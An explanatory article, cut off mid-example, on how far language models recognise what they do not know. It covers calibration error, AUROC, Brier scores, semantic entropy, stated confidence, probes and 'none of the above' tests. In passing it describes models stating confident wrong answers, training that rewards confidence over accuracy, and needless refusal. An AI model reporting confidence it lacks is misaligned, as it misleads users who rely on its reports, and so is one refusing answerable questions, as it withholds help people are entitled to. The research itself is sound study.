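# How far language models recognise what they do not know, and how examples in the prompt improve it

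## What does it mean for a language model to know what it does not know?

In research on large language models, self-knowledge is a model's ability to tell the questions it can answer from those it cannot. These models, the programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, write a fluent reply to almost any question. A wrong reply usually reads much like a right one, so a user who cannot check the facts needs some other sign of which replies to trust, such as a confidence percentage, a hedge or a plain "I don't know". Researchers study how reliable these signs are, and whether a few worked examples in the prompt (the text a user sends to the model) improve them. Much of this work dates from 2022 onwards.

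Here, a model knows a fact if it reliably gives the right answer, and it knows that it lacks a fact if something in its output or internal workings indicates that the fact is missing. This use of "know" implies nothing about consciousness.

### How a model produces an answer

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. In practice, the model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. In the textbook's toy example, a model with a four-word vocabulary reads "So long and thanks for" and gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program draws one token at random according to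 these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

A language model also answers questions by predicting the next token. After "Who wrote The Origin of Species?" the most likely next token is "Charles", and after that "Darwin", because the training text contains many questions followed by their answers.

A setting called temperature, written τ, controls how far the draw strays from the likeliest token. The program divides each logit u by τ before applying softmax:

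P(token i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

At τ = 1, the probabilities stay the same. Jurafsky and Martin show that the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59 at τ = 0.5 and to 0.95 at τ = 0.1. At τ = 100, the four words are about equally likely.

This loop continues even when the model lacks the fact. Softmax always gives every token in the vocabulary a probability, so the model produces a next token for a question about the founder of an obscure village just as it does for the question about Darwin. It answers "I don't know" only if training or the prompt has made those tokens likely.

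Sampling also makes it less clear whether a model "can answer" a question, since the same model may be right on one draw and wrong on the next. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) therefore treat knowing as a matter of degree, measured by the fraction of answers sampled at temperature 1 that are correct. They also point out that token probabilities can understate a model's confidence, because the model may split its probability between different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president".

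### Training, and examples in the prompt

Developers build a model in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across a very large body of text, and an algorithm adjusts its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make the actual next token more probable. Most of what the model knows comes from this stage. Fine-tuning is any further training that changes the weights. One kind is instruction tuning, which uses questions and commands paired with suitable responses. Another is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people mark the better of two replies and training makes replies like the preferred ones more likely. Developers of recent models add reinforcement learning on reasoning problems.

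All of these stages can change how often a model expresses doubt, but the change won't necessarily match what the model knows. If the people comparing replies prefer confident ones, the model will give confident replies more often, whether or not it knows the facts.

In in-context learning, the user puts a few solved examples in the prompt before the real question, and the model's output adapts to them without any change to its weights. Researchers call this k-shot prompting, where k is the number of examples, and call prompting without examples zero-shot. According to Jurafsky and Martin, examples seem to help mainly by showing the task and the output format, and even examples with wrong answers can help. This makes an improvement hard to interpret when the task is to admit ignorance. Examples ending in "I don't know" might help a model identify what it doesn't know, or they might only show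 that "I don't know" is an acceptable reply.

### Questions nobody can answer, and questions one model cannot

An unanswerable question has no known or determinate answer for anyone. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2023) collects such questions in a dataset called SelfAware, including "What will the fastest form of transportation be in 2050?" A knowledge gap is a question that a particular model cannot answer correctly, whether or not anyone else can. Every unanswerable question is therefore a knowledge gap, but many knowledge gaps have answers that somebody has written down.

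The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) defines the difference formally. It represents a piece of knowledge k by the set Qₖ of all question-and-answer pairs that express it. A model lacks k if, for every pair in Qₖ, it gives the right answer a probability below some threshold ε. Humanity lacks k if Qₖ is empty. The survey has a separate category for facts that a model produces under some wordings of a question but not others, so one wrong answer does not prove that the model lacks the fact.

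Recognising the two kinds of question takes different abilities. A reader who knows nothing about the model could identify many unanswerable questions from their wording, such as a future date or an appeal to taste. To judge whether the model knows who founded a particular village, the reader would need information about the model, because the wording of the question doesn't show it.

Studies that mix the two can therefore mislead. Yin and colleagues drew their answerable questions from sets that can be answered from Wikipedia, reasoning that models trained on Wikipedia plausibly knew the answers. Yet in a small sample, GPT-4, the best model they tested, got only about 43% of the answerable questions right. Their scoring would have counted an honest "I don't know" to any of the rest as a mistake.

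A language model may not know the answers to a very large number of answerable questions. Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, wrote questions on 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, each with a sentence of evidence for its answer. They sampled eight answers to every question from five open models, and called a fact known if at least 75% of the answers were right, weak if at least 25% were, and unknown otherwise. Depending on the model and the language, 67% to 93% of the facts were unknown. The researchers chose culturally local facts as a hard case, so the share for everyday questions is surely much lower.

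A four-way division, which Yin and colleagues drew as a quadrant, separates having a fact from recognising that one has it. Applied to a single question, it looks like this:

| | The model registers its position | The model does not |
|---|---|---|
| **It has the fact** | Known known: a right answer with good reason for confidence | Unknown known: the fact is there, but the model doubts it or fails to produce it |
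| **It lacks the fact** | Known unknown: the model signals doubt or declines | Unknown unknown: the model gives a wrong answer with confidence |

Yin and colleagues define self-knowledge as the balance between the two cells in the bottom row, known unknowns and unknown unknowns. The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* uses these terms differently. It counts everything a model doesn't know as "known unknowns" and leaves "unknown unknowns" undefined, for future research. This works for classifying facts, but it leaves out the unknown unknowns, which do users the most harm.

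### Having the information, reporting it and acting on it

"The model registers its position" can mean several things. The model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to a prediction, may contain information about how reliable the model is. The model may report that information when a user asks. It may also act on the information by abstaining, which means declining to answer.

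A model's activations can contain some information about whether it knows a fact, even when its reply expresses no doubt. Aijaz and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that reads internal activations, to tell known facts from unknown ones before the model had written a word. On Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, the probe scored 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Yet the same model hedged on only 5.0% of the facts it did not know in English, compared with 51.5% in Arabic.

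The researchers tested the probe only on clear cases, leaving out facts the model gets right only some of the time. Question length and topic popularity, used alone, predicted far less well, so the probe was not relying only on those. But the probe is a classifier the researchers trained, and its success does not establish that the model uses the same information when it writes.

Tests of reporting take several forms. The benchmark *AwarenessBench* (2026) has the model answer a question and then, in a separate turn, state whether it was able to answer correctly, yes or no. Kadavath and colleagues used two probabilities. P(True) is the probability a model gives to "True" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct, and P(IK) is the model's predicted chance of answering correctly, given before any answer has been proposed. They describe P(True) as a question about the world and P(IK) as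 a question about the model, but add that the distinction is subtle, because a model trained to predict P(IK) might learn how hard questions are in general rather than which ones it can answer itself.

Users can see when a model abstains, but abstention alone is weak evidence of self-knowledge. A model that declines every question never gives a wrong answer, but it has no self-knowledge. *KnowRL* (2025), a paper on training models to recognise their limits, defines self-knowledge by how a model separates tasks it can do from tasks it cannot, and lists needless refusal among the faults that better self-knowledge might fix.

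### Calibration and discrimination

Once a model attaches a number to each answer, one can check the numbers against the results. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match frequencies, so that of 100 answers given at 80% confidence, 80 are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write perfect calibration as

P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

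No finite test can check this at every value of p, so researchers sort the answers into bins of similar confidence. Within each bin B they compare the average confidence, conf(B), with the share of right answers, acc(B). The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin out of n in total:

ECE = Σ (|B| / n) × |acc(B) − conf(B)|

The choice of bins affects the result, since overconfidence and underconfidence inside one bin cancel out. Guo and colleagues used bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues used ten bins with equal numbers of predictions. Figures from different papers are therefore not always directly comparable.

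Suppose a model answers ten questions. It gives five answers at 90% confidence, and four of them (80%) are right. It gives the other five at 60% confidence, and two of them (40%) are right. The model is overconfident by 0.1 in the 90% bin and by 0.2 in the 60% bin. Each bin holds half the answers, so the calibration error is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15.

Users also need confidence scores to help them tell good answers from bad, which calibration does not measure. Six of the ten answers were right, so a model that gave the same answers with 60% confidence in each would have a calibration error of 0, even though its confidence would be useless for choosing among them.

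The missing quality is discrimination, and its usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of right answers with confidence above a threshold against the share of wrong answers above it, as the threshold varies. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. In the example, six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, the two tie in 10, and the wrong answer has higher confidence in 2, so the AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24, or about 0.71. For the model that always gives 60% confidence, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5, the same as chance.

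AUROC has the opposite weakness, because it depends only on the order of the confidences. A model could halve every confidence it gives and keep the same score.

### The Brier score

A measure from weather forecasting takes in both qualities. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried that forecasters who knew how their office would grade them would "hedge" or play the system instead of giving their real opinion. In its modern form for yes-or-no outcomes, his score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and a constant 50% earns 0.25. (Brier's original counted both "rain" and "no rain", so its values are twice as large.) For the ten answers above, the score is

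(4 × 0.1² + 1 × 0.9² + 2 × 0.4² + 3 × 0.6²) / 10 = 0.225.

The single wrong answer at 90% contributes more than a third of the total.

Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she takes to be true, and strictly proper if no other report does as well; the definition here follows Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. The Brier score passes this test. Let p be the true chance that an answer is right and q the confidence the model reports. With probability p the penalty is (1 − q)², and with probability 1 − p it is q². The expected penalty is

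p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The term p(1 − p) does not depend on the reported probability q. The term (q − p)² is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so reporting a probability that is too high or too low increases the expected penalty. If p = 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%.

Some sensible-looking measures would reward a model for misreporting its confidence, whether they are used to train it or to grade it. If the penalty is the absolute difference between confidence and outcome, the best report is 100% whenever p exceeds one half, as an exercise in the teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) asks students to show. With p = 0.7, reporting 70% gives an average penalty of 0.42, while reporting 100% gives 0.30.

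Three ways of attaching confidence to the same ten answers show how the measures differ:

| Confidence on the two groups of five | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.225 |
| 60% and 60% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.240 |
| 80% and 40% | 0 | 0.71 | 0.200 |

The overconfident model scores better than the perfectly calibrated one that always gives 60% confidence, because its confidence levels help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Correcting those levels to 80% and 40% removes the calibration error and lowers the Brier score by 0.025, but doesn't change the AUROC.

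### Precision, recall and F1

Many studies record only whether the model answered or abstained, and usually score it on precision, recall and F1. Precision is the share of abstentions that were warranted, and recall is the share of knowledge gaps on which the model abstained. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both are high. Yin and colleagues score models this way, counting unanswerable questions as the gaps.

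Suppose the model in the example abstains whenever its confidence is below 70%. It withholds five answers, of which three would have been wrong, so its precision is 3/5. There were four wrong answers in all, so its recall is 3/4, and its F1 is 0.67.

Precision and F1 depend on how common gaps are in the test, whereas recall does not. Aijaz and colleagues found that a single sampled answer was enough to flag unknown facts with a precision of 0.91 to 0.97, but calling every fact unknown would have achieved 0.71 to 0.88. Abstaining on every question can also inflate F1. A model that did so in the ten-question example would have a precision of 0.4, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.57, compared with 0.67 when it used its confidence.

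## How can a model's uncertainty be measured?

The most direct measure of a model's uncertainty is the probability it gives to its own answer. In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) compared that probability with accuracy in three early models: Google's T5, Facebook's BART and OpenAI's GPT-2. For a multiple-choice question, they divided the probability of each option by the total for all the options, so that the shares added up to 1. The option with the largest share was the model's answer, and that share was its confidence.

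All three models had poor calibration. A T5 with 3 billion weights had a calibration error of 0.23 on a group of multiple-choice tests. A version fine-tuned further on question answering had an error of 0.095 and got 77% of the answers right, but on a harder test its accuracy fell to 44% and its error rose to 0.22. Most of its confidences were close to 0 or 1. When asked which process produces oxygen and sugar, T5 gave "respiration" a probability of 1.00 and "photosynthesis" 0.00.

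The researchers then tried several remedies on the fine-tuned T5. More fine-tuning, with a loss that compared the right option directly with the wrong ones, reduced the calibration error from 0.095 to 0.057. Temperature scaling, which applies a higher softmax temperature to the options, made the confidences less extreme and reduced the error further, to 0.049. Adding up the probabilities of several paraphrases of each option gave an error of 0.051, as did putting a Wikipedia passage in the prompt. Combining all four remedies gave 0.044 but lowered accuracy by two percentage points.

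How well corrections like these work depends on the questions researchers tune them on. Jiang and colleagues chose a temperature of 1.35 on one group of datasets and tested it on another, where it flattened the confidences too much because the best value was 1.13. The remedies also did little for questions where the model had to pick its answer out of a passage, with the best of them reducing the error only from 0.114 to 0.103.

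### Why the probability of an answer misleads

Chatbots write free text, so there is usually no short list of options to compare. The probability of a written answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(answer | question) = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

Every extra token lowers the product of the token probabilities, so long answers look less certain than short ones. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a two-token answer gets 0.81 and a ten-token answer gets 0.35. Researchers often correct for length by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.9 in both cases. But this assumes that longer answers are no more uncertain than shorter ones, which is only sometimes true.

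Wording is a bigger problem than length, because a model can split its probability among different ways of giving the same answer. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, a model gave the correct answer "devoted" a probability of 0.04 and its paraphrase "dedicated" 0.94. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) explains the problem with a question about the capital of France. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The total probability for Paris is 0.9, although the most likely single answer has only 0.5.

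The usual measure of how widely a model spreads its probability is entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy is 0 when one outcome has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads over more outcomes. It is 0.94 for the three texts above and 0.33 for the two meanings, which have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If the second text were "Rome" instead of "It's Paris", the entropy over texts would still be 0.94, so we cannot use it to distinguish uncertainty about phrasing from uncertainty about the city.

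A false sentence can also get a high probability just because it reads well. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, give the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", in which every word fits the words around it.

### Agreement among repeated samples

Another approach is to ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. If four samples out of five match the model's answer, its confidence is 80%. This needs only the text of the replies, so it works on commercial models whose owners do not reveal token probabilities.

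Xiong and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, by comparing the agreement among five sampled answers with the confidence the model stated when asked once. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.55, little better than chance, while agreement had an AUROC of 0.93. The gain was smaller on questions about professional law, from 0.52 to 0.66, and the average over five tasks rose from 0.56 to 0.73. Agreement probably helps more on maths because wrong calculations produce many different numbers, whereas wrong answers to a law question with only a few options can easily coincide.

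Taking more samples improved the results, but by less and less, while the cost grew in proportion to the number of samples.

### Semantic entropy

A program can easily check whether two numbers match. With sentences, it first has to work out which answers mean the same thing. Kuhn and colleagues do this in three steps, and call the result semantic entropy:

1. Sample several answers to the question.
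2. Group them by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, which a smaller language model judges pair by pair.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, and compute the entropy over the groups.

When token probabilities are unavailable, each group's share of the samples can be used to estimate its probability. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) found in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* that this simpler version works about as well. For example, if a model answers "Where was this composer born?" ten times, and six answers mean Vienna ("Vienna", "She was born in Vienna", "Vienna, I believe"), three mean Prague and one means Budapest, the estimated probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

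| Meaning | Answers | Share p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| Prague | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Budapest | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| **Semantic entropy** | | | **0.90** |

If all ten answers meant Vienna, the semantic entropy would be 0, and if they named ten different cities, it would be ln 10, or 2.30. Counting each wording separately would give 2.30 in both cases if no two answers used exactly the same words.

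Kuhn and colleagues tested the method on models with up to 30 billion weights from Meta's open OPT family. They used about 8,000 questions from each of two datasets: TriviaQA, which has trivia questions without supporting text, and CoQA, which supplies a passage containing the answer. With the largest model, semantic entropy predicted which answers were right with an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA, better than entropy over texts. The model's ten samples contained 1.9 distinct meanings on average when it got a trivia question right, and 3.9 when it got one wrong. Just counting the meanings gave an AUROC of 0.79 on TriviaQA, but only 0.66 on CoQA.

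Farquhar and colleagues repeated the test on a larger scale, with six chat models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families and five datasets covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, Google searches and maths. They withheld the supporting passages because the models made too few mistakes when given them. For each question they sampled ten answers at temperature 1, then sampled another at temperature 0.1 and marked that one right or wrong. Averaged over the 30 pairs of model and dataset, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy over texts. P(True), the model's own probability that its answer is true, scored 0.70.

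The grouping step can fail. When Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 answers by hand, their grouping model was correct about 93% of the time on TriviaQA and 96% on CoQA. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model was asked when a television service launched, and it answered "1998" in some samples and "1 October 1998" in others. The program put these in separate groups because the year does not imply the day, so the model looked uncertain about a date it had right.

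Long replies need an extra step, because two biographies of the same person may differ only in which parts of the life they cover. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people and split the text into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The semantic entropy of these answers identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

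### Asking the model for its confidence

Users can also ask the model how confident it is, with a prompt such as "give your answer and the probability that it is correct". When the model states its confidence in its reply, researchers call this verbalised confidence. It requires only a few extra tokens and applies to the claim as a whole, however the claim is worded.

In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) compared the confidence that ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Llama 2 stated in their answers with answer probabilities estimated from ten samples per model. They had reason to doubt the token probabilities of chat models, because RLHF does not train a model to keep them in line with how often it is right. For ChatGPT, asking for four guesses with a probability for each reduced the calibration error from 0.14 to 0.05 on TriviaQA, and from 0.26 to 0.07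 on science exam questions. The idea of asking for several guesses came from psychology research showing that people become less overconfident after considering alternatives. Words such as "almost certain" worked about as well as numbers, once the researchers had converted them into probabilities using a survey of 123 people.

Most of this gain was in calibration. Tian and colleagues also measured how accurate the models would be if they answered only the questions they were most confident about. On the trivia and science questions, GPT-4 did about equally well whether its confidence was measured from samples or stated by the model. After temperature scaling, its Brier scores were also almost the same, at 0.077 for samples and 0.081 for stated confidence on TriviaQA, and 0.186 and 0.185 on the science questions.

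Xiong and colleagues got less encouraging results when they tested five models, including GPT-4, on maths, common sense, law, ethics and puzzles about dates and objects. The stated confidences were mostly multiples of 5 between 80% and 100%, which suggests that the models were copying how people talk about confidence. GPT-4 was the best of the five, with an average calibration error of 0.18, but its average AUROC was only 0.63. More elaborate prompts reduced the calibration error but did little to improve the AUROC. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step on GSM8K, it got 93.6% of the problems right and gave 100% confidence every time. Its calibration error was therefore only 0.064, even though its confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

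The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Tian and colleagues asked mainly factual questions and emphasised calibration, while Xiong and colleagues asked mainly reasoning questions and weighted calibration and discrimination equally. In both studies, a better prompt mostly improved the overall level of confidence.

### Reading the model's activations

To build a probe, researchers have the model answer a few hundred questions, mark each answer right or wrong, and record the model's activations h, a long list of numbers, for each question. They then fit a classifier, often a logistic regression:

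P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Training finds the weights w and the constant b that best separate right answers from wrong ones. The trained probe then gives a confidence score for any new question with almost no extra computation.

The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* reports that researchers have found signals related to correctness in several parts of a model, including its attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) and its hidden layers. But a probe may learn patterns that hold only for the questions it was trained on. Farquhar and colleagues trained a simple probe on the last layer of each model, using 400 questions per dataset. Its average AUROC was 0.69, below that of semantic entropy, and it did worse when they trained it on one dataset and tested it on another. This drop matters in practice because users ask questions unlike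 those in any training set.

The methods also differ in what they require:

| Method | What it needs | Extra cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | Token probabilities | None |
| Agreement among samples | Text only | Several more answers |
| Semantic entropy | Text, or token probabilities as well | Several more answers, and a second model to group them |
| Verbalised confidence | Text only | A few tokens |
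| Probe | Activations, and marked answers for training | Almost none |

### Comparisons on newer models

Sampling several answers has lost much of its advantage over asking a model how confident it is, at least on some newer models. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared 24 methods that use only the text a model produces. It tested them on two Qwen3 models from Alibaba, DeepSeek-V3.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, with 500 questions from each dataset. On questions with free-text answers, methods that compare five samples had an average AUROC of 0.76 to 0.78, with semantic entropy at 0.76. Asking the model once for a numerical confidence scored 0.72 to 0.77, depending on the prompt, and inferring confidence from hedging words scored 0.70.

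The best single prompt asked the model to divide 100% among several candidate answers and "none of the above". On GPT-5-mini, it beat semantic entropy by 0.07 to 0.13 on all three free-text datasets, using one reply instead of five.

Combining both kinds of evidence raised the average AUROC further, to between 0.79 and 0.83. Wang and Zhang sampled five answers, each with a stated confidence, then grouped the answers by meaning and averaged the confidences within each group. But the extra samples sometimes made calibration worse. On CoQA, where GPT-5-mini was right about 95% of the time, a single stated confidence had a calibration error of only 0.01. Averaging over samples raised it to 0.11, probably because a few stray answers lowered the confidence too much.

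A comparison using mostly small models gave different results. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 methods on trivia, maths and programming, and ranked them by their results on two Qwen3 and two Llama 3.2 models, none with more than 4 billion weights. The top two methods measure how strongly sampled answers support one another. The plain probability of the answer ranked next, ahead of methods that ask the model to judge itself, including verbalised confidence.

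Model size probably explains much of the disagreement. Ou and colleagues found that self-judgement worked better on the larger model in each family, and better on Qwen3 than on Llama 3.2. On the smallest Qwen3 model, verbalised confidence had an AUROC of 0.58 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.70 for semantic entropy. The task matters too, and neither study found a method that was best in every case.

Tests of stronger models have mostly used verbalised confidence, and the results vary widely between models. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) put 200 private multiple-choice questions to 15 models. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score, 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better than older ones. Two models beat the human tester.

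A model can be well calibrated on one kind of question and overconfident on another, so a good result on one is weak evidence about the other. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), the average confidence of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy. But in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a study of models answering questions as agents, the same model gave 123 answers with an average confidence of 98.5%, and only 82.9% of them were right.

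### When the same error comes up every time

If a model makes the same mistake every time, sampling methods will rate it as certain, however many samples are taken. For example, if a model has learned a common myth and repeats it in all ten samples, the agreement is 100% and the semantic entropy is 0, exactly as for a fact it knows well.

Farquhar and colleagues accept this limit. They aim to detect only confabulations, their term for wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next, and exclude errors that a model has learned from its training data. Semantic entropy still predicted mistakes better than the alternatives they tested, so they argue that confabulations made up a large part of those models' errors.

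Tian and colleagues' results on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions, show the effect clearly. Confidence based on ten samples had a calibration error of about 0.45 for both ChatGPT and GPT-4, far worse than on trivia. Asking the models for four guesses with probabilities reduced the error to about 0.20, but ChatGPT's stated confidence still did little to distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones.

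Xiong and colleagues tried to measure uncertainty by adding misleading hints to the prompt, such as "I think the answer might be...", expecting a model to change its answer more often when it was unsure. With GPT-3.5 this gave an average AUROC of 0.70, slightly below the 0.73 from repeating the question without hints. Comparing the answer with that of a different model is more promising. Wang and Zhang describe earlier work in which even a weaker second model added useful information. However, two models trained on the same misconceptions may give the same wrong answer.

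Sampling can also make a model appear to lack knowledge that it has. If a model answers "Name a river in France" with the Seine, the Loire and the Rhône in different samples, its semantic entropy is high, although every answer is right. Statisticians call this variation aleatoric uncertainty because it comes from the question, and they call uncertainty due to missing knowledge epistemic. Semantic entropy does not separate the two, and neither does the probability of a single answer, as *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) points out.

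### From measurement to self-knowledge

A method can predict a model's mistakes even if the model cannot report them. With semantic entropy, an outside program collects the samples, groups them and computes the score, without giving the result to the model. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that language models are better at knowing what they don't know than earlier work had suggested, but that "they just don't know they know what they don't know".

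When Xiong and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 how confident it was in its answers to GSM8K problems, its stated confidence was almost useless for finding its mistakes, with an AUROC of 0.55. Agreement among five sampled answers to each problem reached an AUROC of 0.93. Poor stated confidence therefore does not prove that the model lacks information about whether its answers are right. Wang and Zhang suggest that stated confidence may reflect a learned style of communication more than how certain the model is.

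Verbalised confidence comes closer to self-knowledge in the ordinary sense, since the model itself produces the report. But as Kadavath and colleagues cautioned about P(IK), the model may only have learned which questions are hard in general. To rule this out, researchers can check whether the model predicts its own mistakes better than an outside predictor that sees only the question. They can also look at questions that one model gets right and another gets wrong, where general difficulty doesn't predict which model will fail.

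## Can a model judge whether its own answer is right?

One way to test this is to show a model its own answer and ask whether the answer is true. Kadavath and colleagues built up to this test in steps, using four Anthropic models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion weights. The models had only been pretrained, with no instruction tuning or RLHF.

The multiple-choice tests were BIG-Bench (a large and varied collection of tasks), MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) and TruthfulQA. The tests in which the model had to write its own answer included TriviaQA, GSM8K, arithmetic, LAMBADA (supplying a missing word in a passage) and HumanEval (writing short programs that must pass automatic checks).

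### Choosing from a list

A pretrained model's probabilities depend heavily on the layout of the question. In BIG-Bench's default layout, the model must copy out the full text of the option it chooses. Kadavath and colleagues instead labelled each option with a letter and had the model reply with only the letter, so that it couldn't split its probability between different wordings.

When the answer options were lettered, the largest models were well calibrated across BIG-Bench, and even on TruthfulQA. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included a few solved examples. Within BIG-Bench, models were not noticeably better calibrated on the tasks where they were most accurate.

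A model can choose well from a list without knowing the answer. Suppose a test asks who founded a small English village and offers Cleopatra, Albert Einstein, Elvis Presley and John Harlow. A model that has never come across the village can rule out the first three and give Harlow a 99% probability. It would be well calibrated on questions like this, because the test guarantees that one option is right. If a user asked the same model who founded the village without listing any options, it would have no basis for an answer.

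### "None of the above"

Kadavath and colleagues tested whether the models could judge each option separately by replacing the last option of every question with "none of the above", which became the right answer whenever the option it replaced had been right. Accuracy on MMLU fell sharply and calibration got worse. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose "none of the above" too rarely, and 20 solved examples in the prompt didn't help.

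Newer models have the same weakness. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, tested 28 models on MMLU. When "none of the above" replaced the right answer, DeepSeek-V3's accuracy fell from 90.8% to 65.7% and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 90.1% to 60.3%. When it replaced a wrong answer, scores stayed close to normal, so the phrase alone did not cause the drop. Losses were smaller in mathematics, probably because a model can work out the answer first and then find that it isn't among the options.

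Tam and colleagues also fine-tuned a Llama 3 model on questions of this kind. With the more effective of two training methods, its accuracy rose from 29% to 58% on questions where "none of the above" was the right answer, but fell from 64% to 55% on questions where that option was wrong. Part of the gain therefore came from the model choosing the option more often, whether or not it was correct.

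A model might also pick a wrong option because it never knew the right one. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, ruled this out by counting only the maths questions that a model had answered correctly in each of several runs. They then deleted the right option, told the model to abstain if no option was valid, and announced a penalty for wrong choices. GPT-5 still chose a wrong option 10.2% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 19.4% and Gemini 3.0 Flash 9.1%. For the six models whose prompts they varied, the size of the penalty had little effect, but the instruction to abstain had a large one. When the prompt mentioned only the penalty, Gemini 3.0 Flash chose a wrong option 31.2% of the time.

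Accuracy is also a poor guide to how often a model will choose an answer when the right one is missing. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) took groups of five questions about a long passage, pooled their options into one list and deleted two of the five right answers. The prompt allowed "none" as a reply. Eleven models, running with little or no step-by-step reasoning, still answered between 17% and almost 100% of the questions whose right answers had been deleted. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite both got about 75% of the remaining questions right, but Gemini 3.6 Flash answered 28% of the unanswerable ones and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 70%. In an ordinary multiple-choice version with "none of these" among the options, the range fell to between 10% and 56%, but ten of the eleven models also declined more of the questions whose right answer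 was listed.

*When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (Munot, 2026) shows the widest gap between being calibrated when choosing among options and knowing whether any of them is right. It tests "decision models", which return a probability for each listed option instead of writing text. The models read the facts of human-rights cases and had to choose which of ten articles of the European Convention the state had violated. On cases with exactly one violation, Liquid AI's d1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions both had a calibration error of only 0.01. On cases with no violation, both gave their top choice an average probability of 0.87. When Munot added "none of the above" to the options for these cases, d1 chose it in 7% of cases and Luna in 17%. When the other options were random and plainly irrelevant, both chose it at least 93% of the time.

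### True or false?

Kadavath and colleagues next asked about one answer at a time, without listing the other options. They turned each multiple-choice question into two, one proposing the right answer and the other a randomly chosen wrong one, and asked whether the proposed answer was true or false. On BIG-Bench, the 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated, except that it was overconfident when its probabilities were close to 0 or 1. It could therefore judge options one at a time, even though it had made poor use of "none of the above".

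The last step was to replace the human-written options with the model's own answers. The model first answered a question at temperature 1, and the researchers pasted its answer into a second prompt. For a question about Vienna, the second prompt would look like this:

```
Question: Which river flows through Vienna?
Proposed Answer: the Rhine
Is the proposed answer:
(A) True
(B) False
The proposed answer is:
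```

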